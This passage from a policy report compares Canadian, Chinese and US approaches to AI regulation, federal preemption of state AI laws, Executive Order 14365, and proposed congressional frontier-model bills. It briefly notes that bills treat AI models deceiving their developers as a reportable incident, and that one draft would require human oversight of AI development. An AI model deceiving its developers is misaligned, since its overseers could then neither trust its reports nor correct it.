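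Ontario's rule for employers is also modest. Since 1 January 2026, employers that publicly advertise a job have had to state in the advertisement whether they use AI to "screen, assess or select applicants", under the Government of Ontario's *Requirements related to publicly advertised job postings*. Ontario's *Rules and Exemptions re Job Postings* (2024) exempts employers with fewer than 25 employees on the day they post the advertisement. It defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations.

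A retailer with 40 employees and shops in both provinces would face a different rule in each. In Toronto, its job advertisements would have to say that software screens applications, but the rule wouldn't give rejected applicants a right to an explanation or a human review. In Montreal, section 12.1 wouldn't require anything in the advertisement, but an applicant rejected by software alone could ask for the reasons and challenge them. With 20 employees, the retailer would be exempt from Ontario's rule but not Quebec's. Quebec's rule is more useful to someone wrongly rejected, but Ontario's covers more people because it applies even if a manager makes the final choice.

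### Shenzhen and Shanghai

Shenzhen and Shanghai passed China's first local laws on the AI industry within a month of each other in 2022. Shanghai's took effect on 1 October and Shenzhen's on 1 November. Both laws mainly promote the industry by directing city departments to open up public data, provide shared computing power, support research and find places where companies can try out new products.

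Both cities base their restrictions on risk. Shenzhen requires high-risk applications to be assessed in advance, and relies on disclosure beforehand and monitoring afterwards for the rest. It also forbids some practices outright, such as using algorithms to discriminate unfairly between customers on price. Shanghai puts high-risk products on a list and reviews whether they are necessary, legitimate and controllable. Neither regulation sets a computation threshold or requires anything like a frontier developer's safety framework, and both leave officials to decide which products are high-risk.

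Shenzhen and Shanghai also relax rules in ways that no American frontier law does. Shenzhen allows trials of low-risk products that meet advanced international standards even where China has no standard of its own, so a start-up can test such a product before the national government decides how to regulate it. Shanghai allows its departments to list minor violations that they will not punish.

In 1992, China's national legislature gave Shenzhen, a special economic zone, unusual freedom to depart from the details of national statutes as long as it respects their basic principles. Shanghai's ordinary regulations may not contradict national law. The legislature's standing committee can annul a local regulation, national regulators can issue rules that supersede it, and a city can't go to court to defend its powers. The national government tolerates local experiments because the damage from a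 failure is mostly confined to a single city, and ministries can copy the ones that succeed.

Self-driving cars are the clearest example. Shenzhen passed rules on registering them and on liability for accidents in 2022, when national traffic law barely covered either. National ministries opened a pilot scheme for highly automated cars in November 2023. There is less evidence that the cities' general AI regulations shaped national policy. National rules on recommendation algorithms already provided for supervision by risk level in March 2022, before either city acted, so the cities may have borrowed the idea from the national government.

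China regulates AI mainly through national rules. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) covers three of them: the rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI services. Under the generative AI rules, in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. The company applies through the cyberspace office of its province or province-level city, which passes the application to the national regulator. Officials in Shanghai therefore examine the products of leading developers, but they apply a national standard. These rules do not cover a company that only trains a model or uses it internally, whereas SB 53 requires reports on internal use.

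### Why American states are in a different position

| Place | Where its power comes from | How the centre can override it | Binding AI rules | Leading developers based there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec | Constitution | Valid federal law that conflicts | Automated decisions | None |
| Ontario | Constitution | Valid federal law that conflicts | Job advertisements; internal directive for ministries | Cohere |
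| Shenzhen | National grant of special powers | Annulment or new national rules | Risk-based supervision, some bans | Tencent, Huawei |
| Shanghai | National law on local legislation | Annulment or new national rules | Risk-based supervision | MiniMax, StepFun |
| California | Constitution | Valid federal law | Frontier models, chatbots and others | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta |

In law, Canadian provinces have better protection from their national government than American states do. The US Supreme Court has read Congress's power over interstate commerce so broadly that Congress could almost certainly regulate AI in hiring, lending and consumer products. Canada's Parliament would have to show that such a law did not intrude on the provinces' power over property and civil rights. The federal cabinet can in theory annul a provincial statute, but it last did so in 1943.

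American states have gone further on frontier models partly because Congress struggles to pass laws. A Canadian prime minister with a majority can usually get a bill through the House of Commons, but an American president needs both chambers to pass it, usually with 60 votes in the Senate. State frontier laws therefore depend on a deadlock in Congress that could end.

Location matters at least as much. Ontario could probably impose safety duties on Cohere, which is based in Toronto, but most chatbots Ontarians use come from companies in California. The province could regulate those companies only as sellers, and a company that disliked the terms could withdraw from a market of about 16 million people. California has more than twice as many people, as well as the developers' offices, staff and records. New York and Illinois are closer to Ontario's position, since most of the leading laboratories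 are based elsewhere. The two states' laws rely on developers wanting to do business in large states, and on California having already required much of the same work.

Canadian politicians seem to expect rules on the most capable models to come from above the provinces. AI minister Evan Solomon said in September 2026 that provincial regulators could write rules with "more legislative teeth" for data centres, according to *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”* (2026). Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* reports that he and Prime Minister Mark Carney have been promoting a "global technology stability board" to address the global risks of AI. That division makes sense for a country with few frontier developers, because a provincial law could do little about a model trained in San Francisco or Hangzhou.

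## Can the president or federal agencies override state AI laws?

The president cannot cancel a state AI law by order. A federal agency can override one only if Congress has given it the power to do so, and Congress has given no agency clear power over AI models. In his executive order of 11 December 2025, President Trump tries to work around these limits through lawsuits, conditions on grants and agency statements.

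### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption comes in three kinds. The simplest is express preemption, in which Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate some subject. For example, the federal cigarette-labelling law bars states from imposing advertising rules "based on smoking and health" on brands whose packets carry the federal warning.

Conflict preemption doesn't require such a clause. It applies if a company can't obey both the federal and the state law, or if the state law is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve. Obstacle arguments are easier to make because they depend heavily on how a judge describes Congress's purpose. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several restraint systems, and the Supreme Court held that the federal safety rule blocked a lawsuit against Honda for not fitting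 an airbag.

Field preemption applies where Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that states cannot regulate it, even with laws that agree with federal law. Nuclear safety is the standard example. No federal statute regulates AI nearly that thoroughly.

All three kinds of preemption depend on valid federal law, because the Supremacy Clause gives priority only to the Constitution, treaties and federal laws. A regulation can count as federal law, as the one in *Geier* did, if a statute authorised the agency to make it. The Supreme Court said in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress gives it that power, and the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) quotes this passage against the administration. The Court is also reluctant to infer field preemption from an agency's detailed rules, because agencies write detailed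 rules on nearly every subject.

A president acting alone has even less power to override state law. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum telling state courts to reconsider the cases of certain Mexican prisoners, so that the United States would comply with a judgment of the International Court of Justice. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the memorandum did not bind Texas, even though the United States had a treaty obligation to comply with the judgment.

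### What the executive order asks for

EO 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens with the administration's case for one national standard. The administration argues that America is racing its adversaries for supremacy in AI and that state regulation slows American companies down. It says that fifty state regimes make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. It also says that some states, such as Colorado, push developers to build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some regulate beyond their own borders.

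The complaint about having fifty different state regimes is serious for chatbot companies, which already face different reminder rules in different states. It is weaker against the frontier laws, which are largely copied from one another and exempt most start-ups from their heavier duties. In any case, it is an argument for a federal statute, which the order partly acknowledges by saying that the administration "must act with the Congress".

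Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI explains in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (2025) that the order directs officials to take steps that would make preemption easier later, or make state laws harder to pass and enforce. The order does not itself claim to preempt anything.

| Tool | Legal basis cited in the order | Deadline | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
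| Justice Department task force to sue states | None beyond the attorney general's power to litigate | 10 January 2026 | Set up on 9 January; the department joined the Colorado case in April |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | Statute on the duties of Commerce's telecoms agency | 11 March 2026 | Unpublished in late June |
| Conditions on broadband grants | Broadband provisions of the 2021 infrastructure act | 11 March 2026 | AI condition unpublished in late June; states still lacked full guidance on the money in late September |
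| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on a disclosure standard | None | 90 days after the Commerce list | Waiting for the list in late June |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement on preemption | FTC Act's ban on unfair or deceptive practices | 11 March 2026 | Proposed on 1 July; still a proposal in late November |

The order also commissioned a legislative proposal, which the White House published in March 2026. Under the order, the proposal must not call for preempting state child-safety laws. Bullock notes that this exception applies only to the proposal, so the order does not stop the Justice Department from suing over a chatbot law for children or an agency from withholding a grant because of one. Either action is unlikely for political reasons.

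### The task force

The AI Litigation Task Force exists only to challenge state AI laws. The order suggests arguing that these laws burden interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt them, or that they are otherwise unlawful.

The Justice Department can sue without new authority, but it needs a federal law that the state has violated. *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, argues that the power to litigate does not include the power to make law. Bullock expected the task force to find "slim pickings" because few federal AI regulations exist for a state law to conflict with. A company with a good preemption claim could bring it without the government's help. Bullock thinks the interstate-commerce argument is unlikely to succeed against the frontier laws.

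In xAI's suit against Colorado, the state agreed to pause enforcement of its AI law on the day the department intervened, and the court then blocked enforcement. Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, wrote for the Washington Legal Foundation in June 2026 that this was the task force's first win. That overstates the result. The court did not rule on the merits but stayed enforcement because the legislature was likely to replace the law, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026). The federal government has also filed in the free-speech case over Minnesota's nudification law.

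Jung is more persuasive on the strategy's limits. A lawsuit attacks one statute at a time and can take years, and a private company, rather than the department, started the Colorado case. On 29 November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) still listed as an open question whether the task force would get a court ruling before Congress passed a statute.

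### The Commerce Department's list

Commerce was supposed to list the state laws that conflict with the order's policy. At a minimum, the list must include laws that make models alter "truthful outputs" and laws that may unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information. The disclosure laws could include California's SB 53 and the two laws modelled on it. A draft of the order that leaked in November 2025 criticised SB 53 by name and dismissed catastrophic risk as speculation. The signed order left out both passages, so Bullock considers SB 53 a probable target rather than a certain one.

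The list would have no legal force. The statute behind it sets out the work of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of Commerce that advises on telecoms policy, and contains no provision for annulling state law. A company that stopped following SB 53 because Commerce had called it onerous would still be liable for fines in California.

But two other tools depend on the list. The broadband condition applies to states whose laws are on it, and the FCC's 90 days begin when Commerce publishes it. Jung reported that by 22 June Commerce had published neither the list nor the broadband notice, and that the FCC was still waiting.

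### The threat to broadband money

Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme (BEAD) in 2021 with $42.45 billion to bring fast internet to places without it. NTIA divided the money among the states and territories in 2023. In June 2025 it restructured the programme to cut costs and withdrew its approval for "non-deployment" spending, meaning anything other than building networks. Bullock cites an estimate that more than $21 billion will fall into that category. The order directs NTIA to deny this money to states with listed laws "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

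A funding condition like this leaves the state law valid, so it is not preemption. The state decides whether to keep the law or accept the money.

Congress has wide power to offer states such a choice. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 per cent of certain highway funds from states that allowed drinking under 21. The Court said that a condition must be clear enough for a state to know what it is accepting and must relate to the purpose of the spending, and that it may not require the state to act unconstitutionally. Congress also may not pressure states to the point of coercion. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court found coercion where states that refused to expand Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, risked losing over 10 per cent of their budgets.

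An agency must also show that Congress authorised the condition. Trump's first administration issued an order to withhold grants from "sanctuary" cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration officers. A federal appeals court ruled against the order in 2018 because Congress had not attached that condition to the money.

The AI condition is also weakest on authorisation. The provisions the order cites deal with how states apply for broadband grants and what they may spend them on, and they do not mention AI regulation. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to use BEAD money as leverage for a moratorium on state AI laws. Courts are wary of reading much into a failed proposal, but NTIA would find it hard to argue that Congress had implicitly authorised such a condition four years earlier.

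It is less clear whether the condition relates to the programme's purpose. The order directs NTIA to explain how a patchwork of AI laws threatens broadband networks. To a commentator in Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, this wording looked like an attempt to establish that link. The link is weak, since requiring a suicide protocol for chatbots, for example, does not slow the laying of cable. Still, courts have rarely struck down a condition for being unrelated to a grant, so it would be risky for states to rely on that argument.

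States have a better argument about clarity. They had been planning around their shares for more than two years before the order was issued, and "onerous" has no definition that a legislature could check a bill against before voting. NTIA could answer that it had not finally approved the non-deployment money, so it was not changing the terms of a completed deal.

Coercion would be the hardest claim to win. A single payment of $21 billion is about 0.7 per cent of the roughly $3 trillion that American states together spend each year. That share is far closer to the highway money in *Dole* than to Medicaid funding.

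A state that lost its money over an AI law would therefore have a good chance in court, mainly on the question of authorisation. But the threat of losing money can influence states even without a lawsuit, and Bullock considers the funding section the part of the order most likely to affect state legislation. He quotes the commentators Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who observed that small conservative states with large rural populations need the money, while California and New York can manage without it. If so, the threat puts the least pressure on two of the three states with frontier laws. Brennen, however, found no clear link between broadband money and how much states legislated in 2026.

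NTIA's delays have left the size of the threat uncertain. The agency's head, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee on 30 June that guidance on about $20 billion would come "this summer" (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). NTIA had issued a new policy notice by early September, but states would have to wait for more guidance (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). At the end of the month, states still didn't know how they could use all their funds, and senators of both parties were asking for answers (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026). In the autumn, advocacy groups in California urged the state to refuse $1.4 billion because they feared that the conditions would override state regulations (Neenan, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*, 2026).

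Beyond broadband, the order directs every agency to consider whether it may attach an AI condition to its discretionary grants, which it awards by choice rather than by a fixed formula. A state with an offending law might have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasts. Each agency would need authority for such a condition under the statute that governs the grant. The order sets no deadline.

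### The FCC and a federal disclosure standard

The order calls for the FCC to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Such a standard would matter more to frontier developers than anything else in the order, because the state frontier laws are mostly about disclosure.

It cites no statute that would let the FCC do this. The commission regulates communication by wire and radio, and an AI model is software that people reach over a network. If that were enough to give the FCC authority, it could also regulate online banking. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court held that the commission could not impose a blanket ban on state net-neutrality rules for broadband providers after disclaiming the authority to write such rules itself. The FCC's case against state AI laws is weaker, because AI developers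 are further from its jurisdiction than broadband companies are.

### The FTC's proposal on Colorado

The FTC's commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement about the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. The proposal named Colorado, and the FTC said that the state's AI act appears to coerce companies into altering their models' output. The FTC published the draft on 1 July 2026, almost four months late according to *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026), and took comments until 31 July.

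The FTC argues that AI companies lead people to believe their systems aim for the best and most accurate answer, so a company that secretly steers its system towards some other goal deceives them. A state law that required secret steering would therefore require a violation of the FTC Act. The commission concedes that the act has no express preemption clause, and instead argues that the act overrides such a law because the two conflict.

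A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants might fear liability in Colorado and adjust its scores, without telling anyone, so that women pass as often as men. The FTC could call that deception, and it says that complying with state law would be no defence. But the firm could obey both laws by telling its customers about the adjustment. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) makes a similar point, that state duties on discrimination and transparency can arguably coexist with honest disclosure. It adds that the FTC could still use the obstacle argument, claiming that laws like Colorado's make undisclosed distortion more likely. That would be a very broad reading of "obstacle", since nearly any regulation gives some company a reason to hide something.

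Colorado had also repealed the law that the FTC mostly describes. The commission objects to the replacement too, because developers might still be liable when customers use their products to discriminate.

Twenty-one attorneys general, led by Massachusetts, told the FTC that only Congress or the courts can declare a state law preempted. A joint comment from three advocacy groups, published by EFF (2026), adds that the policy would itself violate the First Amendment by having the commission judge which AI outputs are accurate enough.

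A policy statement announces how an agency intends to enforce the law, and courts don't have to accept its views on preemption. The Food and Drug Administration once asserted in the preamble to a regulation that its approval of drug labels overrode state lawsuits, but the Supreme Court gave that assertion no weight in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). The FTC could displace a conflicting state law by making a valid, binding rule on deceptive practices, but that requires a slow formal procedure, which the agency has not started on this issue.

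Even if the FTC's theory prevailed completely, it would barely affect the frontier-model laws, which don't dictate a model's output. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* notes that the commission also has no objection to companies blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks.

### How far the critics agree

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) makes the fullest case against the whole strategy in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), filed with the FTC. EPIC argues that the Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress, that Congress has tried and failed to stop state AI laws, and that the White House cannot stop them through an executive order or an agency instead. Against the FTC's theory, EPIC argues that customers expect companies to obey the law, so a company that ignores a state AI law is more likely to be deceiving them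 than one that complies.

EPIC supports state AI laws as policy, so a reader might discount its legal view. Jung doesn't share that enthusiasm and says that federal oversight of AI has a firm basis in policy and constitutional law, yet he calls Congress the only branch with authority for broad preemption. The Harvard essay reaches the same conclusion from the separation of powers. EPIC goes too far only in suggesting that agency action can never preempt state law. *Geier* shows that it can when Congress has given the agency the power to make the rule.

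### The White House Accord

The administration also asked AI companies for voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), Vice President JD Vance presented the accord as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

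The Accord had no dates until the White House announced some on 3 December, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

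These promises cannot override a duty imposed by state law. The Accord is neither a statute nor a regulation, so it creates no federal law that a state law could conflict with. The Supreme Court has let some presidential agreements override state law, as in *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), but those were agreements with foreign governments about the claims of Holocaust victims, and a deal with six companies is not foreign policy. The White House was considering whether to give the Accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The administration would still need authority from Congress to preempt state law that way.

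An auditor hired under the Accord could also carry out the audit that Illinois requires from 2028, but only by meeting the state's conditions on independence, access and publication. State officials can accept some equivalent federal rules on reporting incidents, but the commitments announced in December include no such reporting duty. The Accord may also give states more to enforce, since an attorney general can use a company's specific public promise to hire an outside auditor in a deception case if the company doesn't hire one.

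## Should Congress replace state frontier rules with a national one?

Unlike the president, Congress can override the state frontier laws by passing a statute. It has good reasons to write national rules for frontier models, and many defenders of state law agree. The case for removing state laws before equally strong federal duties take effect is much weaker. In 2025 the House of Representatives nevertheless voted to block nearly all state AI laws without setting federal rules to replace them.

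### The case for national rules

Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI law at the University of Texas, made the case for a national rule to a House subcommittee eleven days before SB 53 became law. In *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025), he proposes that the federal government alone regulate the development of frontier models, while states regulate how people use AI within their borders.

Frazier starts from national security, warning that AI has made biological weapons easier to build and that defences haven't kept up. A pathogen released in Ohio would spread to other states, and no state has the intelligence agencies needed to judge such a danger. This is a strong argument for federal action, but it doesn't show that state law gets in the way, because a company can give a federal department the same document it gives California on how it tests for weapons risks.

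He also argues that conflicting state rules would be ruinously expensive. A training run can last for months, and laboratories can't afford a separate one for each state, so a change made to satisfy one state ends up in the model that everyone uses. This would be a serious problem if states told developers how to train their models, but the laws of California, New York and Illinois don't, and one safety framework could satisfy all three. They do duplicate some paperwork, such as incident reports, and one federal report could replace the three state ones.

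Frazier claims that state rules on development impose an unusual burden, and cites an article published by Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) in support. The venture-capital firm invests in AI companies, so it stands to gain if developers have fewer legal duties. He also cites OpenAI's forecast of what a patchwork of state laws would do to frontier development. Both firms have money at stake, which doesn't make them wrong, but their predictions need checking against what the laws require.

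His last argument is that Texans haven't consented to California's rules, which may shape the models they use, because they can't vote out California's legislators. This objection has force against a law that delays a model or changes what it can do, as SB 1047's shutdown duty might have. It has less force against a disclosure law, since Texans can read a published safety framework too. And if no legislature acts, Texans still don't get to decide, because a few companies, most of them based in California, decide for them.

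### The case for the states

States have moved faster than Congress. California passed SB 53 a year after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In the House, eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, compares AI with social media, writing that Congress failed to regulate social media companies and in effect left them to regulate themselves (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

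*AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) makes the best historical argument for the states, drawing on how the country divided authority over earlier technologies. Cities regulated electric power first. States began to take over in 1907. Courts later struck down state attempts to regulate interstate wholesale sales, and in 1935 Congress gave a federal agency control of those sales. Nobody could have sensibly divided authority this way in the 1880s, when power could travel only a few miles. Bullock concludes that Congress should override state AI law one narrow category at a time, once it knows what federal rule it wants instead.

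Frazier's side has a good answer to the claim that states are useful places to experiment. A state that tries a new school curriculum can compare its pupils with those in neighbouring states, but a frontier developer offers much the same model everywhere, so nobody will be able to compare accident rates under Illinois law with those under Texas law. State laws have still helped legislators learn how to draft. The leading House bills of 2026 borrowed definitions from SB 53 and included compulsory audits like those in Illinois.

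A harder problem for Bullock is that electricity regulation took half a century to reach a federal settlement, and there may be less time to settle the rules for frontier models. He partly accepts this, writing that frontier development is largely a matter of interstate commerce, which the federal government would ideally regulate, and that premature rules can be hard to undo.

Bullock and Frazier therefore disagree mainly about what should happen until Congress regulates frontier models, and less about who should eventually regulate them. Frazier says federal inaction on a national issue can't be what "invites or permits state action". That is hard to defend as policy, because the state frontier laws only make developers duplicate some paperwork, while without any law the public learns only what developers choose to reveal.

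### A uniform rule can be strict

The complaint about a patchwork of state laws supports having a single national rule, but that rule could be strict or lenient. Congress has passed both kinds. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 stopped states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" and cut federal regulation of them too. Federal law also stops states from adding their own requirements for medical devices, but a federal agency reviews the riskiest devices before companies can sell them.

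Deregulating air fares made sense because passengers who dislike a price can choose another airline. But the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease mostly aren't the AI developer's customers, so competition does little to protect them. A company that objects only to inconsistency between state laws should accept a strict national rule as readily as a lax one.

In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation joined groups as different as Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies in a letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding safety standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. They also wrote that Congress should not trade strong state laws for "weaker federal standards".

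### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year moratorium that would have barred states and cities from enforcing almost any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. It would have covered laws on chatbots' suicide protocols as well as laws on developers' safety frameworks. Bullock found no precedent for a clause that removed so much state law without replacing it.

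Republicans had put the clause in a budget bill because the Senate can pass such a bill with a simple majority. But the Senate's Byrd rule requires everything in the bill to affect the budget, and a ban on state laws has little effect on it. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how the Senate Commerce Committee tried to solve this in June by making money from the BEAD broadband programme conditional on states complying with the moratorium. Its supporters later renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause", cut it to five years and exempted laws that apply to everyone. On 1 July 2025 the Senate removed it from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

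The margin exaggerates how many senators opposed preemption itself. By the time they voted, the deal had collapsed, and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it. The vote does show that a ban without federal safeguards no longer had support. In November 2025 Republicans tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress reliably passes. That attempt failed too, and President Trump signed EO 14365 the next month.

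### From the White House recommendations to the FRONTIER Act

In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress bar states from regulating AI development and not create a new federal regulator for AI. If Congress followed this advice, it would adopt Frazier's limit on the states with little of the federal regulation he wanted in return. The recommendations also state the administration's belief that training models on copyrighted material is lawful, but would leave the question to the courts (Manatt, *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*).

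Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose amendment had removed the moratorium, issued her own draft that month. She wanted "one federal rulebook for AI", but with a duty of care on developers and protections for children who use chatbots, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first bipartisan draft to combine detailed frontier duties with preemption. Their Great American AI Act would have made frameworks, incident reports and audits national duties and let state attorneys general help enforce them. In return, for three years it would have barred state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office, the draft would also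 have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, which was receiving $15 million.

Critics thought the draft would preempt too much state law. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal frontier framework yet proposed but judged that its preemption would make it do more harm than good. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, found the draft's treatment of incidents mixed because it dropped the state laws' requirement of actual harm but left out models that deceive their developers.

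Seven weeks later, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office shows that it fixed some weaknesses in the state laws. Developers would have to report stolen model weights even if no one had been hurt, and deception was again a reportable incident. The bill also classified developers by spending as well as revenue. A start-up with $100 million in revenue that had spent $2 billion on AI over three years would have to publish a safety framework, which SB 53 does not require it to do.

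The largest developers would also have had to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government to judge whether a company's precautions are adequate. Illinois's auditors check only whether a company has complied. The federal benchmark was odd, though, because it treated precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A very profitable model might therefore pass despite a risk that the public would find shocking.

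In exchange, the bill would have barred states from imposing new duties in three areas it covered: transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and verification, and incident reporting. This was close to Bullock's advice that Congress should displace state law only where it sets a federal rule instead. The summary doesn't list whistleblower protection among the barred subjects, so California's and Illinois's whistleblower rules would probably have survived.

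By September, a stricter and broader draft bill was circulating in the Senate. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

### The three proposals of December 2026

Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November 2026. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, outlined their SAFE AI Act the same day and have since released a discussion draft. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

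| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | One Democrat | One Democrat | Two Democrats, one Republican |
| Before a model's release | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Must meet government safety standards |
| Who evaluates | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
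| Can government block a model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stronger state law | Stays in force | Stays in force | Stays in force |

MONITOR would introduce licensing, which no state has done. The SAFE AI draft goes further in other ways. Evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before it sold them, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require "meaningful human oversight" of development. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research, in which models build their own successors without people directing the work.

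Hashim and colleagues call these bills the strongest so far, but consider delay the SAFE AI draft's biggest problem. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after enactment. All three state frontier laws will have taken effect by then, so keeping them would give the public some protection in the meantime.

The sponsors give different reasons for leaving room for the states. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, quotes her calling the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" that lets states adopt stronger protections. Maloy says it leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Her support shows that not all Republicans want Washington to have the final say. But Obernolte, who co-led the original FRONTIER Act, is not a sponsor of the version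 that drops its ceiling on state rules. Trahan says they are still talking.

### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. They will chair the committees and decide which bills reach the floor, which makes another moratorium without federal safeguards very unlikely. They can also hold hearings and subpoena company records without the president's agreement.

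Enacting a law is harder. Any bill the current Congress hasn't passed expires when its term ends on 3 January, so the sponsors will have to introduce their proposals again. The proposals will need the 60 Senate votes that most bills need, and either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

Trump has said that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). None of the three proposals would provide that, because states could still add to the federal rules. An obvious compromise would give Democrats binding safety standards and Trump a limit on further state duties. Whether it would be a good one depends on how broadly Congress wrote the limit and when the limit took effect.

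### How to write a preemption clause

The most important choice is whether the national rule should be a minimum standard or a ceiling. The federal minimum wage is a minimum standard, and many states require employers to pay more. A ceiling stops states from requiring more than the federal rule does. For frontier models, a minimum standard is safer if the federal rule turns out to be weak, but it leaves companies with several sets of duties. States can reduce that burden by accepting compliance with federal rules in place of their own requirements, as the three frontier laws already allow in some cases.

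Congress also has to decide which subjects the clause covers. Frazier divides development from use, but some duties involve both. For example, the report that SB 53 requires at release describes tests run during development, but the duty arises from putting the model on the market.

Most drafts exempt laws that apply generally, such as fraud laws. This exemption can let courts impose requirements that state legislatures cannot. The June draft, for example, would have barred Florida's legislature from imposing certain conditions on OpenAI's new models. But because the draft preserved common-law claims, the state could probably have continued to seek the same conditions through its public-nuisance claim.

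Trahan's office said it chose three years because an expiry date forces Congress to revisit the issue. A barred state law isn't repealed, so a state could normally start enforcing it again when the bar ended. But a temporary bar can become permanent. In 1998 Congress banned new state taxes on internet access for three years, then renewed the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016.

A single word can make it unclear which state laws a federal bill would override. The July FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers. SB 53 already applied, so California could have argued that its obligations weren't new, but the bill's sponsors named SB 53 in their summary as one of the clause's targets.

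### One Californian law under four clauses

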